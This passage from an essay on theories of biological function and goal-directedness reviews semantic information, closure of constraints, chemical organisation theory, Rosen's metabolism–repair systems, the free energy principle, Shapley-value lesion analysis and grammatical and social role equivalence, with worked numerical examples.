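The paper accepts that functional information has a value only relative to a specified function, and that nobody can yet calculate it for most complex systems. It argues that this dependence is "not subjective" because one can specify the function and the environment objectively. This is true of the calculation, since two people who agree on hydrogen storage as the function will get the same number of bits, just as two people who agree on a distortion measure will. But they could still disagree about whether hydrogen storage is a function of anything on Titan.

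If persistence is always the function, pebbles that survive a century of waves have undergone selection for it, and the fourth requirement, that some systems should have no purposes, becomes hard to meet. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* uses the phrase "selection for function" but warns that the word "function" may mislead. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, by contrast, describes functional information as a system's ability to maintain its integrity and carry out functions. This description builds one particular function, maintaining integrity, into a measure that Szostak defined for any function.

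### Information that a system needs in order to persist

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also single out persistence, but they use it to sort the information a system already has. They wanted a definition of meaningful, or *semantic*, information that does not depend on a system's history. On the selected-effects approach, a small dark spot in a frog's view means a fly because snapping at such spots fed the frog's ancestors. On this approach, nothing inside a newly built synthetic cell has meaning, because the cell has no ancestors.

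Their definition starts by dividing the world into a system and its environment, and choosing a time span and the probabilities of the starting states. For example, a small organism has food to its left or right and stands on red or grey soil, with all four combinations equally likely. It has stored both facts correctly, so it shares 2 bits of mutual information with its surroundings. It walks towards the remembered side and starves if the food is not there.

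The next ingredient is *viability*, a measure of how well the system continues to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure it as minus the entropy of the system's state at the end of the time span. Living things occupy a tiny share of the possible arrangements of their atoms, so a system whose state is very uncertain is unlikely to be alive. Suppose a surviving organism ends up in one of 4 equally likely arrangements, one for each possible memory, and a starved one decays into any of 1,024. With its memory intact, the organism always survives, so its entropy is 2 bits and its viability is −2.

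One then *scrambles* the correlation by reassigning the memories at random, without changing how the organism or environment behaves afterwards. Half the organisms now walk the wrong way. The final entropy is 7 bits, which is 1 bit for whether the organism lives plus the average of 2 and 10 bits for its arrangement. Viability has dropped from −2 to −7, so the stored information had a viability value of 5 bits.

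Scrambling only some of the stored bits shows which ones were responsible. Randomising the remembered soil colour makes no difference, but randomising the remembered side of the food starves half the organisms. Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider every way of making the system unable to distinguish some environments, and among those that leave viability unchanged they choose the one that preserves the least mutual information. The preserved information is the semantic information. Here it is 1 bit out of 2, so the *semantic efficiency* is one half. The method also assigns a content to each state. For example, a memory of "food left, red soil" means only that the food is on the left.

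Three of their informal examples show what the definition is meant to distinguish:

- Swapping rocks between fields hardly changes how many have crumbled after a year, so the information a rock has about its field has very little value.
- A hurricane needs energy from a warm sea, but if one moves it to another warm sea under a cool atmosphere, it will be in much the same condition an hour later.
- A bird that has hidden food in a forest and remembers where is more likely to die within the year if one moves it to a different forest.

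They also simulated an agent in a row of five places, with food equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle with 2.32 bits of information, which specify exactly where the food is. It can eat from the next place along, so it does not need to distinguish the middle three places, and only 1.37 bits are meaningful. Given a measure of survival, the program derived which differences to ignore from how the agent moves and eats. Rate–distortion theory does not provide a way to do this.

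### Simulated foragers and protocells

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to a forager that moves at constant speed and burns fuel at a constant rate. The forager turns towards food that comes within a distance R and eats any food within a smaller distance r. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime. They made its direction sensor increasingly noisy, running 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels.

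Lifetimes hardly changed until the noise reached a threshold, and then they fell steeply. Small errors do little harm because a forager that sets off in slightly the wrong direction still passes close enough to the food to eat it. The largest error that is always harmless is the angle whose sine is r/R. If r is half of R, that angle is 30 degrees either way, so the sensor has to narrow the direction to one sixth of the full circle, which takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The threshold does not depend on the forager's speed or metabolism, and it was the same for four ways of searching.

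These bits differ slightly from the semantic information that Kolchinsky and Wolpert defined. A perfect direction sensor supplies infinitely many bits, and any noise makes the forager take a slightly longer path to its food. If viability has to stay exactly the same, all of those bits are meaningful. To get 2.6 bits, someone has to decide how much loss of lifetime to treat as negligible.

Sowinski and colleagues call viability "endogenously defined", in contrast to a utility function that comes from outside. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, however, say that the scientist determines the viability function in their own framework. Both descriptions partly fit the forager. It stops working when its fuel runs out, but the modellers decided that having fuel counts as existing and that a longer life counts as better.

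According to Sowinski and colleagues, the only earlier application of the framework was a short study of synthetic cells that did not develop it further. *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) uses Szostak's measure instead, with viability as the function. Its simulated cells need a strand of a certain kind of molecule to help run their metabolism. The functional information is 1.34 bits, which corresponds to about 63 suitable strands in a set of 160. The set consists of the strands for which simulations existed, and a different set could give a different figure.

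### Correct information and the wrong response

Kolchinsky and Wolpert want their account to allow for mistaken information, and they count information as mistaken when its viability value is negative. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. If the small organism did the same, it would always starve and end with an entropy of 10 bits. Scrambling its memory would lower the entropy to 7 bits, so the information would have a value of −3 bits. A negative value does identify a fault, which is the second requirement. But the mutant's sensor correctly indicates where the food is and the fault is in its response, so the test detects misused information rather than mistaken information.

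LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, examine the difference between having information and using it well. To measure how one binary element of a system influences another, they toss a random coin to decide whether to flip the first element. They then calculate the mutual information between the coin toss and the second element's later behavior. Ordinary mutual information can be positive just because two things have a common cause, and intervening at random avoids this problem.

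They prove that, in a simple task with a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, successful regulation requires a positive amount of such information. The proof assumes that the disturbances are unpredictable and need different responses, and that no other route leads from them to the output. The calculation used for the weather station shows that a controller that responds correctly to two equally likely disturbances 89% of the time must have at least half a bit of information about which one occurred.

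The converse fails, because LuValle and colleagues also construct controllers with identical information profiles and opposite results. A thermostat that heats when the room is cold and cools when it is hot passes one bit from its sensor to its heater, and so does a thermostat wired to do the reverse. To say which one regulates the room, we need to know what temperature the room should be. LuValle and colleagues also measured influence in 2,000 ordered pairs of rules for *cellular automata*, rows of cells that each update according to their neighbours. One of their scores rises when a disturbance persists inside a system, although a system that repairs damage would erase the disturbance. They do not treat any of the scores as a measure of life or agency, and they leave tests of viability to future work.

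### How much the modeller decides

Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, the bird's memory of its caches is meaningful when the caches belong to the environment. If the system includes both the bird and its caches, moving it to another forest leaves the memory as useful as before, so the information about the caches no longer counts as meaningful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that one could still measure information between parts of the system, but somebody would then have to choose the parts.

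The time span makes as much difference. Over the next hour a well-fed bird will probably survive whether or not it remembers its caches, and after a century it will be dead either way. Information contributes little to the hurricane's viability partly because the example covers only hurricanes over warm seas. Suppose instead that one samples air masses from around the world, follows them for several days, and defines viability as the chance of being a hurricane at the end. Scrambling would then move some hurricanes over land, where they would die out, so being over warm water would become meaningful to them.

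Negative entropy can also give the wrong answer about survival. Suppose the small organism lives somewhere so cold that if it starves, it always freezes into the same arrangement. When its memory is scrambled, the final entropy is 1 bit for whether it lives, plus the average of 2 bits and 0 bits for its arrangement. The total is 2 bits, the same as before, so by this measure none of its information is meaningful, even though half of the organisms starve. Measuring viability by the probability of being alive corrects this, but then someone has to specify which arrangements are alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid doing so in general because it is extremely hard even in the case of a bacterium.

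They defend their approach on the grounds that viability, unlike most utility functions, applies to any physical system, and that nearly every other goal requires staying in existence. They also propose choosing the boundary, time span and starting probabilities that maximise semantic information, which might pick out agents automatically. They leave open whether to maximise the number of meaningful bits or their value. Maximising the number would favour an animal that needs ten bits to find a small snack over one that needs a single bit to avoid a cliff, while maximising the value would reverse the ranking. They also suggest deriving viability from the system's attractors, although an animal's final attractor is death.

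Using even a perfect measure of survival would mean choosing a purpose. Some salmon return to the stream where they hatched, spawn there and die. If viability means the individual fish's survival, the information that guides it home has negative value, like the information used by the bacterium that swims away from food. But the framework also allows the system to be the whole population, and the same information keeps the population in existence.

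## Goals that arise from a system's own upkeep

A stone lasts without doing anything, but a bacterium falls apart unless it keeps using food to rebuild its enzymes and membrane as they wear out. Some of what it does keeps it going, and some brings it closer to breaking down. Many theoretical biologists conclude that such a system has its own standard of success, whereas a thermostat needs a user to set its target. The organisational account of function relies on this idea. *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026) points out that the main mathematical versions all take the form of a fixed point, meaning that when the organisation acts on itself, the result is the same organisation.

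### Constraints that maintain one another

Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio formalized the idea in 2015. A *constraint* is something that alters a process but stays the same while the process runs. An enzyme may convert a molecule in a thousandth of a second and come out unchanged, so it is a constraint at that time scale. Over days the enzyme wears out, and other processes have to replace it. A set of constraints is closed if each depends on another member for its upkeep and helps maintain at least one other.

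In a cell, ribosomes build enzymes, some enzymes build the membrane's fats, and the membrane keeps in the materials that ribosomes are made of. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) describes the same pattern with three constraints that channel energy into the processes that build those constraints.

A small model shows where a standard might come from. Let x, y and z be the amounts of ribosomes, enzymes and membrane. If all three decay at the same rate and we measure time in average lifetimes, then

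dx/dt = pz − x

dy/dt = qx − y

dz/dt = ry − z

where p, q and r are the rates at which each constraint helps to build the next. If the product pqr is below 1, all three amounts dwindle to nothing. If it is above 1, they grow until something else limits them. With p and q both at 1.2, r must be at least 0.69. Enzymes that manage only 0.5 fall short of a standard that nobody typed in. But similar arithmetic determines whether a nuclear chain reaction continues, since each neutron must lead on average to at least one more. The threshold comes out of the model, but the judgement that it is better to be above it does not.

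What counts as a constraint depends on the question being studied. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, gives the example of a red blood cell, which is a constraint for someone studying the chemistry inside it but part of the flow for someone studying the circulation. Montévil and Mossio accept that any actual description of closure is partial, and they allow a "tendency to closure" that comes in degrees.

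The philosopher Justin Garson objects that upkeep accounts attribute functions to too many things. A gas leak that knocks out anyone who comes to repair it contributes to its own persistence. So does a panic disorder, because each attack leaves the sufferer more nervous. The formal definition excludes the leak because it has no set of constraints that rebuild one another. The panic disorder is harder to exclude because it occurs inside a body that does have such a set. Moreno and Mossio can reply that some parts of the body regulate others, and that a nervous system that detects danger where there is none is regulating badly. This reply works if false alarms harm the body's upkeep more than they help it, which is an empirical question. Rider thinks the account need not answer every such case, because its value lies in guiding research, for example on how breast tissue forms. That may be a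 good reason to use the account, but it leaves open whether panic attacks have a function.

### Sets of reactions that can keep going

*Chemical organisation theory* starts from a list of substances, called species, and the reactions among them. A set of species is *closed* if its reactions produce only members of the set. It is *self-maintaining* if all the reactions its members can take part in could run at once, at some positive rates, without any member running down. In symbols, there must be a list of positive rates v with

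Sv ≥ 0

where the matrix S records how much of each species each reaction makes or uses up. A set that is both closed and self-maintaining is an *organisation*.

*Emergent Complexity in Nuclear Reaction Networks* (2026) considers the reactions a → b and 2b → a. The pair is not self-maintaining, even though each reaction makes the species that the other uses up. To keep b from running down, the first reaction must go at least twice as fast as the second. To keep a from running down, the second must go at least as fast as the first. No positive rates satisfy both conditions.

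A third reaction can supply a from outside. If a → b runs at rate 2 and the other two reactions run at rate 1, each species gains 2 and loses 2, so the set containing a and b is an organisation. These rates can arise from the concentrations. If a → b runs at a rate equal to the concentration of a, 2b → a runs at the square of the concentration of b, and the supply stays at rate 1, the concentrations settle at 2 for a and 1 for b, and return there after a small disturbance.

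*A Structural Theory of Admissible Transitions in Biological Reaction Networks* (2026) reports a theorem that any set of species that persists in such a system must be an organisation. An organisation can still die out, however. With the reactions 2x → 3x and x → nothing, x qualifies as an organisation because its amount stays constant when both reactions run at equal rates. But if they run at rates x² and x, x dies out from any starting amount below 1.

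Passing the test also doesn't show that something has a goal, because very simple systems can pass it. The water in a leaking pond is an organisation with one member, because the inflow can match the leak. So is a substance that takes part in no reactions, as *The Complexity-Stability Debate, Chemical Organization Theory, and the Identification of Non-Classical Structures* (2019) notes. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from the CLEA research centre in Brussels, therefore counts only *resilient* organisations as goal-directed, meaning those that have to act to maintain themselves and that succeed despite disturbances. It excludes the circular currents that form in a liquid heated from below, since slight cooling can destroy them. But the pond recovers when somebody adds or removes a bucket of water, so resilience to disturbances alone doesn't exclude it. Excluding it requires an account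 of what makes something an action, which the reaction network does not contain.

### Rosen's circle of maps

From the late 1950s the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen described organisms without any rates at all. In his *metabolism–repair systems*, metabolism is a map f from a set A of materials to a set B of products:

f: A → B

One can think of f as the enzymes. Because enzymes wear out, a repair map Φ uses the products to make f again:

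Φ: B → H(A, B)

where H(A, B) is a set of maps from A to B. Φ wears out too, so a replication map β has to make Φ from f:

β: H(A, B) → H(B, H(A, B))

This could go on forever, but Rosen stopped it by identifying β with one of the products in B. Metabolism then makes β, β makes Φ, and Φ makes f. He called such a system *closed to efficient causation*, meaning that it produces everything that causes change within it.

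Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, argues that the last step needs no derivation, though Rosen thought he had derived it from the structure of the maps. The only condition on β is that it turns f into Φ, and one can always pair such a map with some element of B. That a product in a real organism turns f into Φ is then a hypothesis for biologists to test.

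Rosen's most disputed claim is that no computer can simulate such a system. Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, answer with the lambda calculus, a notation for computation in which the same expression can serve as a map, an input or a result. If fA stands for the result of applying f to A, Rosen's circle becomes

fA = B, ΦB = f, Bf = Φ

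Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

The lambda calculus has an operator that solves any equation of this kind, so a suitable f exists and a computer can run it. This f is a program that outputs B, which outputs Φ, which outputs f.

The equations also have a trivial solution. Let f be a program that returns a copy of itself for any input. Then B and Φ are copies of f, and all three equations hold. Nothing in this system decays or needs repair, so circular production alone does not give a system anything to succeed at.

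Rosen's defenders, including his former student Aloisius Louie, reply that a computer cannot handle his loop because it is *impredicative*, meaning that its parts are defined by reference to a whole that includes them. Mossio and colleagues deny that the loop is impredicative and add that some impredicative systems are computable anyway. They accept Rosen's point that the reading head of a Turing machine performs every operation, and that no program builds the head that runs it. A computer can therefore reproduce the pattern of an organism's dependencies without being closed in Rosen's sense, so the two sides seem to disagree about little except the meaning of "model".

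The dispute continues, however. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that closure is all or nothing and that adding mechanisms to a system never produces it, which conflicts with the idea of a tendency to closure. In *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, Korbak (2023) objects that Rosen's argument relies on models that leave out time and materials. In the model of the cell, the circle is either complete or not, but how long it lasts depends on the rates, which Rosen's diagram does not include.

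### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is an attempt to show that anything that keeps its form and has a boundary behaves as if it had beliefs about its surroundings. It starts with the boundary. Let μ be the internal states, η the external states, and b the states in between, through which each side affects the other. The states b form a *Markov blanket* if, once we know b, the inside tells us nothing more about the outside:

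p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) · p(μ | b)

The *surprise* of a state x is −ln p(x), where p(x) is the long-run probability of x. If a system subject to random disturbances settles into a stable long-run pattern, its average motion has two parts. One goes down the slope of surprise, and the other circulates without changing it. If random draughts disturb the room under proportional control on a cold day, its temperature forms a bell curve around 16 degrees. The temperature's average motion, −5(T − 16), leads straight to that least surprising value, not to the 20 degrees set on the dial.

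The last step introduces beliefs. If each blanket state goes with an average internal state and an average external state, one can read the internal average as a guess about the outside. *Variational free energy* is

F = −ln p(b, μ) + D

where D is zero if the guess matches the actual distribution of external states, and positive otherwise. Lowering F then resembles improving a belief, or acting to make the world fit it.

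Three quantities with equal random disturbances show the best case:

dη/dt = −η + b/2

db/dt = −b + η/2 + μ/2

dμ/dt = −μ + b/2

Here b is an exact Markov blanket. When b is 4, η and μ both average 2, so one can treat μ as a guess about η. But the equations are symmetrical, so one can equally treat η, the outside state, as a guess about μ, the inside state.

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) gave counterexamples to the central lemma of Friston's early formulation and showed that the definitions of the Markov blanket in different papers are not equivalent. They also argued that key steps need unstated assumptions, without which the talk of inference is not justified.

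Miguel Aguilera, Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley tested the argument on simple linear systems in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* They found that blankets exist only for a narrow range of settings, in which the inside and the outside influence each other in an unusually balanced way. A wall illustrates the problem. Suppose that the wall's temperature follows the weather and the room's temperature follows the wall's:

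db/dt = η − b

dμ/dt = b − μ

The outdoor temperature η drifts back to its own average, and all three temperatures have equal random disturbances. The wall is the only link between the room and the weather, but the wall is not a Markov blanket. If the wall is at a given temperature and the room is warm, the wall was probably warmer a while ago and is now cooling, so it is probably colder outside. For a fixed wall temperature, the correlation between the indoor and outdoor temperatures is about −0.04. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) finds a similar problem in two standard models.

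Aguilera and his co-authors also objected that the argument confuses the rate of change of an average with the average rate of change. In the symmetrical example, when b is 4, the internal state's average rate of change is −2 + 4/2, which is 0. But b is falling at an average rate of 2, so the average internal state for a given b is falling at a rate of 1. The supposed belief is therefore changing even though the internal states that supposedly hold it are, on average, not changing.

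Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, accept some of Biehl and colleagues' observations but deny that any of them undermines the principle. Their defence relies on how the circulating part of the motion may link the different groups of states, and on the difference between exact and approximate inference. Replying to Aguilera and colleagues, Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa worked out when limited coupling produces a blanket in systems whose long-run distribution is a bell curve, and agreed that it does not always do so. Dalton Sakthivadivel has argued that approximate blankets are common in systems with many sparsely connected parts, and the wall's small correlation is consistent with this.

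The claim about surprise holds for a very wide class of noisy systems with a stable long-run distribution, including a pond in irregular rain. Exact blankets exist in systems with balanced two-way coupling, and in others that meet extra conditions. Where a blanket exists and the two sets of averages match up, the belief interpretation holds as a correspondence between averages, but this does not imply that the internal states carry out inference at each moment.

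The free energy principle does not require a system to do anything to survive. It also has the same trouble with malfunction as the view that goals are attractors, because the faulty thermostat's 23 degrees becomes the least surprising temperature. An animal's long-run probabilities describe its corpse, so the modeller has to use probabilities from the period when it is alive. A Markov blanket is a statistical feature of a model and, unlike a membrane, is not built and repaired by the organism. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) therefore uses Markov blankets only to redescribe an organisation already identified in another way.

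### A flame, a spider and a pacemaker

A candle flame melts and vaporises wax, and the burning vapour supplies the heat to melt more. Chemical organisation theory can model this with wax (w), heat (h) and three reactions: a steady supply of w, w + h → 3h, and h → nothing. At rates of 1, 1 and 2, the amounts of w and h stay constant, so the lit candle is an organisation. The unlit candle is also an organisation, since w accumulates when there is no h.

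Closure of constraints is stricter. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) says that candles and tornadoes have processes that sustain one another, but their constraints don't necessarily do so. A candle's wick guides the wax, but the flame burns the wick instead of rebuilding it. The flame also maintains the rising current of hot air that draws in oxygen, however. If this current counts as a constraint, the flame fails to qualify only because closure requires several constraints that maintain one another.

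In some spiders, the mother's tissues turn to liquid and her young eat her. As with the salmon that die after spawning, the constraint account can give this a function only by counting the young as part of the system. Chemical organisation theory handles the case more easily because its species are kinds of thing, not individuals. Suppose each mother m becomes two young y, and half the young grow into mothers while the rest die. Then m and y together form an organisation, although m alone is not even closed. But only the lineage persists, so if persistence sets a standard, that standard applies to the lineage and not to the spider. The free energy principle handles the case less well if its probabilities come from the spider's own life, because dying this way takes her into states she has never been in.

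Cars and thermostats do not build or repair their own constraints, so their parts get no functions from upkeep. The account needs a second theory to explain those parts' functions, presumably one based on what makers and users want. López-Díaz and Gershenson say a synthetic system could qualify under the account if it maintained itself as organisms do.

An electronic pacemaker is a harder case. It helps maintain the body by setting the heart's rhythm, as a patch of heart tissue did before it failed. Under strict closure, a part has a function only if the body also maintains that part. The body rebuilds the tissue but not the pacemaker, so the tissue had a function and its replacement has none. This conflicts with the third requirement, that different materials can serve the same function. Dropping the maintenance condition would give the pacemaker a function, but it would also give sunlight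 the function of keeping plants alive.

### Preserving viability and anticipating the future

In *A Matter of Time* (June 2026), López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish three conditions that accounts of upkeep often conflate. A system is *autonomous* if it regenerates the constraints it depends on. It is *goal-directed* if its organisation steers it towards states in which it can survive and returns it to them after disturbances. It is an *agent* only if it also changes how it interacts with its surroundings in response to what may happen, using an internal structure that it produces and revises itself. A cell that repairs a torn membrane preserves its viability but only restores what it had before, so the repair alone does not make it an agent. A machine that predicts well is not an agent either if engineers chose its sensors, goals and model. Some defenders of the free energy principle make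 a similar distinction, reserving genuine agency for systems that can model the outcomes of actions they have not taken.

The paper proposes two measurements to detect anticipation. The first is how much an organism's internal variables improve predictions of its future viability, beyond what its present surroundings and reactions predict. The second is how much disrupting those variables impairs actions that preserve viability, compared with unspecific disruptions that do equal damage. Both are necessary because the first alone could reflect a correlation and the second alone could reflect ordinary feedback. López-Díaz and Gershenson expect little anticipation in synthetic vesicles that grow and reproduce, and perhaps more in single-celled slime moulds, but the paper reports no measurements of either.

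The proposal makes closure testable. An investigator can disable a suspected constraint and see whether the system restores it, then repeat the test with different boundaries and time scales. But the investigator must first specify the boundary, the time span and what counts as viability, as in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's framework. For example, an experiment may show that a cell replaces a disabled membrane pump and dies if it cannot, but the investigator has already chosen survival as the standard.

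## Deriving a part's role from the whole

If someone has to choose a standard for the whole system anyway, they can start from that standard and work down to the parts. In *Telic intuitions across the sciences* (2022), mrcbarbier, a theoretical ecologist who trained as a physicist and writes under this name on the forum LessWrong, argues that functional explanation always works this way, from whole to part. On his view, explaining a heart by its function means starting from the requirement that the animal stay alive and deriving a requirement on the heart. Existing mathematics mostly builds wholes out of parts, and he thinks that researchers who set out to explain roles usually slip back into asking how small things combine into larger ones.

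Working downwards from the whole to a part can be done with existing mathematics. In the artery model, the pressure settles at RQ, the resistance times the heart's output. If the body needs a pressure of at least 60 millimetres of mercury and R is 1, the heart must deliver at least 60 millilitres a second. If the vessels widen and R falls to 0.5, it must deliver at least 120. So the requirement on the heart follows from the requirement on the body and the state of the other parts. But this calculation works only because the modeller has already given the heart's output its own term. mrcbarbier wants a theory that identifies the roles and relates them to one another without first describing what fills them.

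Grammar is the only science he knows of that has tried to build such a theory. Grammarians separate what a word is from what it does in a sentence. "Cat" is always a noun, but it is a subject only in some sentences, such as "The cat sleeps". A phrase built on a verb can also be a subject, as in "To sleep is pleasant". Linguists discover these roles by altering sentences, asking native speakers whether each whole sentence is still grammatical, and using the answers to classify its parts. For example, "The snow melted" and "The victim shouted" look alike, but English allows "the melted snow" and not "the shouted victim". This suggests that snow is in some way the object of melting.

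Two of these alterations are useful far beyond language. We can remove a part and see how the whole fails, or replace it with another and see whether the whole still works.

### Removing parts

Suppose a system works exactly when part C and at least one of parts A and B are present. The human body is roughly like this, with the heart as C and the kidneys as A and B, since people can live with one kidney. Removing the heart stops the system, but removing either kidney alone does not, so an investigator who removes one part at a time would conclude that the kidneys have no role. Removing both kidneys reveals the mistake, but not how much credit each kidney should get.

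In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide credit among the parts. His method adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each part with the average difference it makes when added.

| Order of arrival | Part that makes the system work |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C makes the difference in four of the six orders, and A and B in one each. Their *Shapley values* are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For a system of n parts, *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives the formula

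φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here v(S) measures how well the system works with only the parts in S, |S| is the number of those parts, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i. For A, only the set {C} contributes, and its weight is 1! · 1!/3!, or 1/6. The values always add up to the performance of the complete system.

Credits found by removing one part at a time may not add up to the value of the whole. A body needs both a heart and lungs, so if the whole is worth 1, removing either organ loses all of that value. Each organ gets a credit of 1, for a total of 2. Keeping only one organ at a time gives each a credit of 0. The Shapley value gives each a credit of 1/2, for a total of 1. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) finds the same pattern in the paths through a small network, where removing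 one path at a time counts an interaction between two paths twice and keeping one path at a time never counts it.

The value also gives half the credit to each of two parts when either alone would be enough. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses this case, with two computer models that always give the same answers, to show that the value can't detect redundancy. Two parts that are both necessary get the same values as two parts of which only one is needed. Removing one part at a time distinguishes these pairs, so it makes sense to use both methods.

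According to *Neuron Shapley* (2020), the Shapley value is the only way to divide credit among parts that satisfies a set of desirable properties. One of these is that two parts get equal credit if they make the same difference when added to any set of the other parts. The heart and the lungs meet this condition in the example, although neither can replace the other. The Shapley value therefore measures how much a part contributes without identifying what the part does.

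Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested removal on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the processor of an early Atari games console, which has 3,510 transistors. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. In 1,565 cases the removal had no effect, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. The remaining transistors, fewer than 400, mattered for some games but not others. Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that the chip contains *Donkey Kong* transistors, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game may need and another may not.

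Yet *Donkey Kong* won't start without these transistors. Cummins's account ties a part's role to whichever capacity one wants to explain, so helping to start the game counts as a role of these transistors, but not a very informative one, because it leaves out the circuits between the transistor and the game. An engineer would first explain the game by circuits such as adders, and then explain the transistor by its place in an adder. Jonas and Kording think that removing transistors would reveal more if the processor could be made to repeat a single operation, but choosing that operation requires already knowing what the intermediate circuits do. They are also careful about applying their result to brains, which are organised differently and can sometimes reassign the work of a damaged area.

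Removing parts in combination can reveal roles that are not apparent when parts are removed one at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, evolved a network of 19 artificial neurons to play *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. One neuron made the player do nothing when active, and removing it hardly changed the score. But cutting that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. An input kept pushing the network towards doing nothing, and this connection held that action back. The network froze when the connection was cut, but played normally again when the input was cut as well. Neurologists have also seen a second brain injury partly undo the effects of a first, in both animals and people.

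Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal, and the do-nothing neuron ranked as the most important. They take this as evidence that single removals are biased. However, the intact network plays almost as well without the neuron, so the single removal correctly measured the neuron's effect when the rest of the network is intact. The Shapley value averages over networks with many kinds of damage, so its relevance depends on whether such damage ever occurs. Fakhar and Hilgetag also point out that the value does not reveal mechanisms. They worked out why the network froze by recording the activity of its neurons.

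Each added part doubles the number of combinations, which is a practical obstacle. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to patients, with 150 areas of the brain as the parts. There are more than 10⁴⁵ possible combinations of damaged and intact areas, and researchers can study only those that strokes produce.

mrcbarbier suggests looking at how the whole fails as well as whether it fails. A sentence may fail because the hearer can't tell what it is about, which is the kind of failure that nouns prevent, or because the hearer can't tell when the event happened, which tense prevents. In the same way, blood stops moving in a body without a heart, while waste builds up in one without kidneys. Sorting failures by kind would distinguish the heart from the lungs, which the Shapley value does not. But a body without a heart also stops thumping,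 so the investigator still has to decide which failures to record.

### Substituting parts

In mathematics, a *language* is any set of strings of symbols. One example is the set of strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. Two strings x and y are equivalent as beginnings if, for every continuation z, xz and yz are either both in the language or both outside it. The strings "aba" and "bb" are equivalent because adding z to either one gives a string in the language exactly when z has an even number of a's. For "a", z must have an odd number, so "a" belongs to a different class. Every string falls into one of these two classes.

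In the 1950s John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved that a machine with finitely many internal states can recognise a language if and only if the language has finitely many such classes. The smallest such machine has exactly one state for each class, and any two smallest machines are identical apart from the names of their states. The smallest machine for the even a's has two states, which we could call "even so far" and "odd so far". Correctly matched brackets need infinitely many states, because each number of open brackets requires a different number of closing ones.

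This derives roles from a requirement on the whole. The only input is a rule for which complete strings are acceptable. The theorem supplies the states and shows that no machine with fewer states can apply the rule. This holds whatever the machine is made of, so a clerk who flips a light switch at every "a" would do as well as an electronic circuit.

The theorem concerns the beginnings of strings, whereas a word can occur anywhere in a sentence. Kuriyama (2014), in *Distributional Learning of Context-Free Languages under Fixed Finite-Semigroup Typing*, uses a stricter relation that covers every position. The *distribution* of a string x in a language L is the set of all surroundings in which it is acceptable:

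D(x) = {(u, v) : uxv is in L}

Two strings are interchangeable if they have the same distribution. Strings can be equivalent as beginnings without being interchangeable. For example, if the language is the set of strings that end in a, the empty string and "b" are equivalent as beginnings, because whether the whole string ends in a depends only on what follows them. But they are not interchangeable after an a, because adding the empty string leaves a string that ends in a, while adding b does not.

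If x is interchangeable with x′, and y with y′, then xy is interchangeable with x′y′, so one can calculate with the classes themselves. For the even a's, joining two strings from the same class gives an even string, and joining strings from different classes gives an odd one. This rule relates the roles to one another without reference to any particular string. *Relative Prime Factorization and Finite-State Presentations under Fixed Finite-Monoid Observation* (2026) describes a similar view of grammar, in which categories such as "noun phrase" correspond to sets of strings, and the theory concerns how these sets contain one another and combine.

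For a real language, nobody can test a word in every possible sentence. One shortcut is to assume that two strings that share one context share them all, but this is false for English. "She is easy to please" and "She is eager to please" are both fine, yet only "easy" fits into "It is … to please her". The assumption is false even for the language that contains just "a" and "aa". Both strings can stand alone, but putting an "a" in front of them gives "aa", which is in the language, and "aaa", which is not. Kuriyama weakens the assumption by comparing only strings of the same type, where the type could be, for example, whether a string's length is odd or even. The weaker assumption holds for this language because "a" and "aa" have different types, but the learner has to know the types in advance.

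### Roles in social networks

Sociologists arrived at substitution by studying families. Harrison White's first book modelled kinship as a set of links between people in different positions, and outlined the idea that people in similar positions are more or less substitutable (Books & Ideas, 2025). Lorrain and White (1971) developed this idea algebraically in *Structural Equivalence of Individuals in Social Networks*. Two people are *structurally equivalent* if they have the same ties to the same other people.

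Suppose Dr Lee treats Tom and Una, and Dr Shah treats Vera. Tom and Una are structurally equivalent because each has one tie, to Dr Lee. The two doctors are not equivalent, since they treat different people, and Vera is not equivalent to the other patients. Structural equivalence is too strict for most social roles, because two people can both be doctors without sharing any patients.

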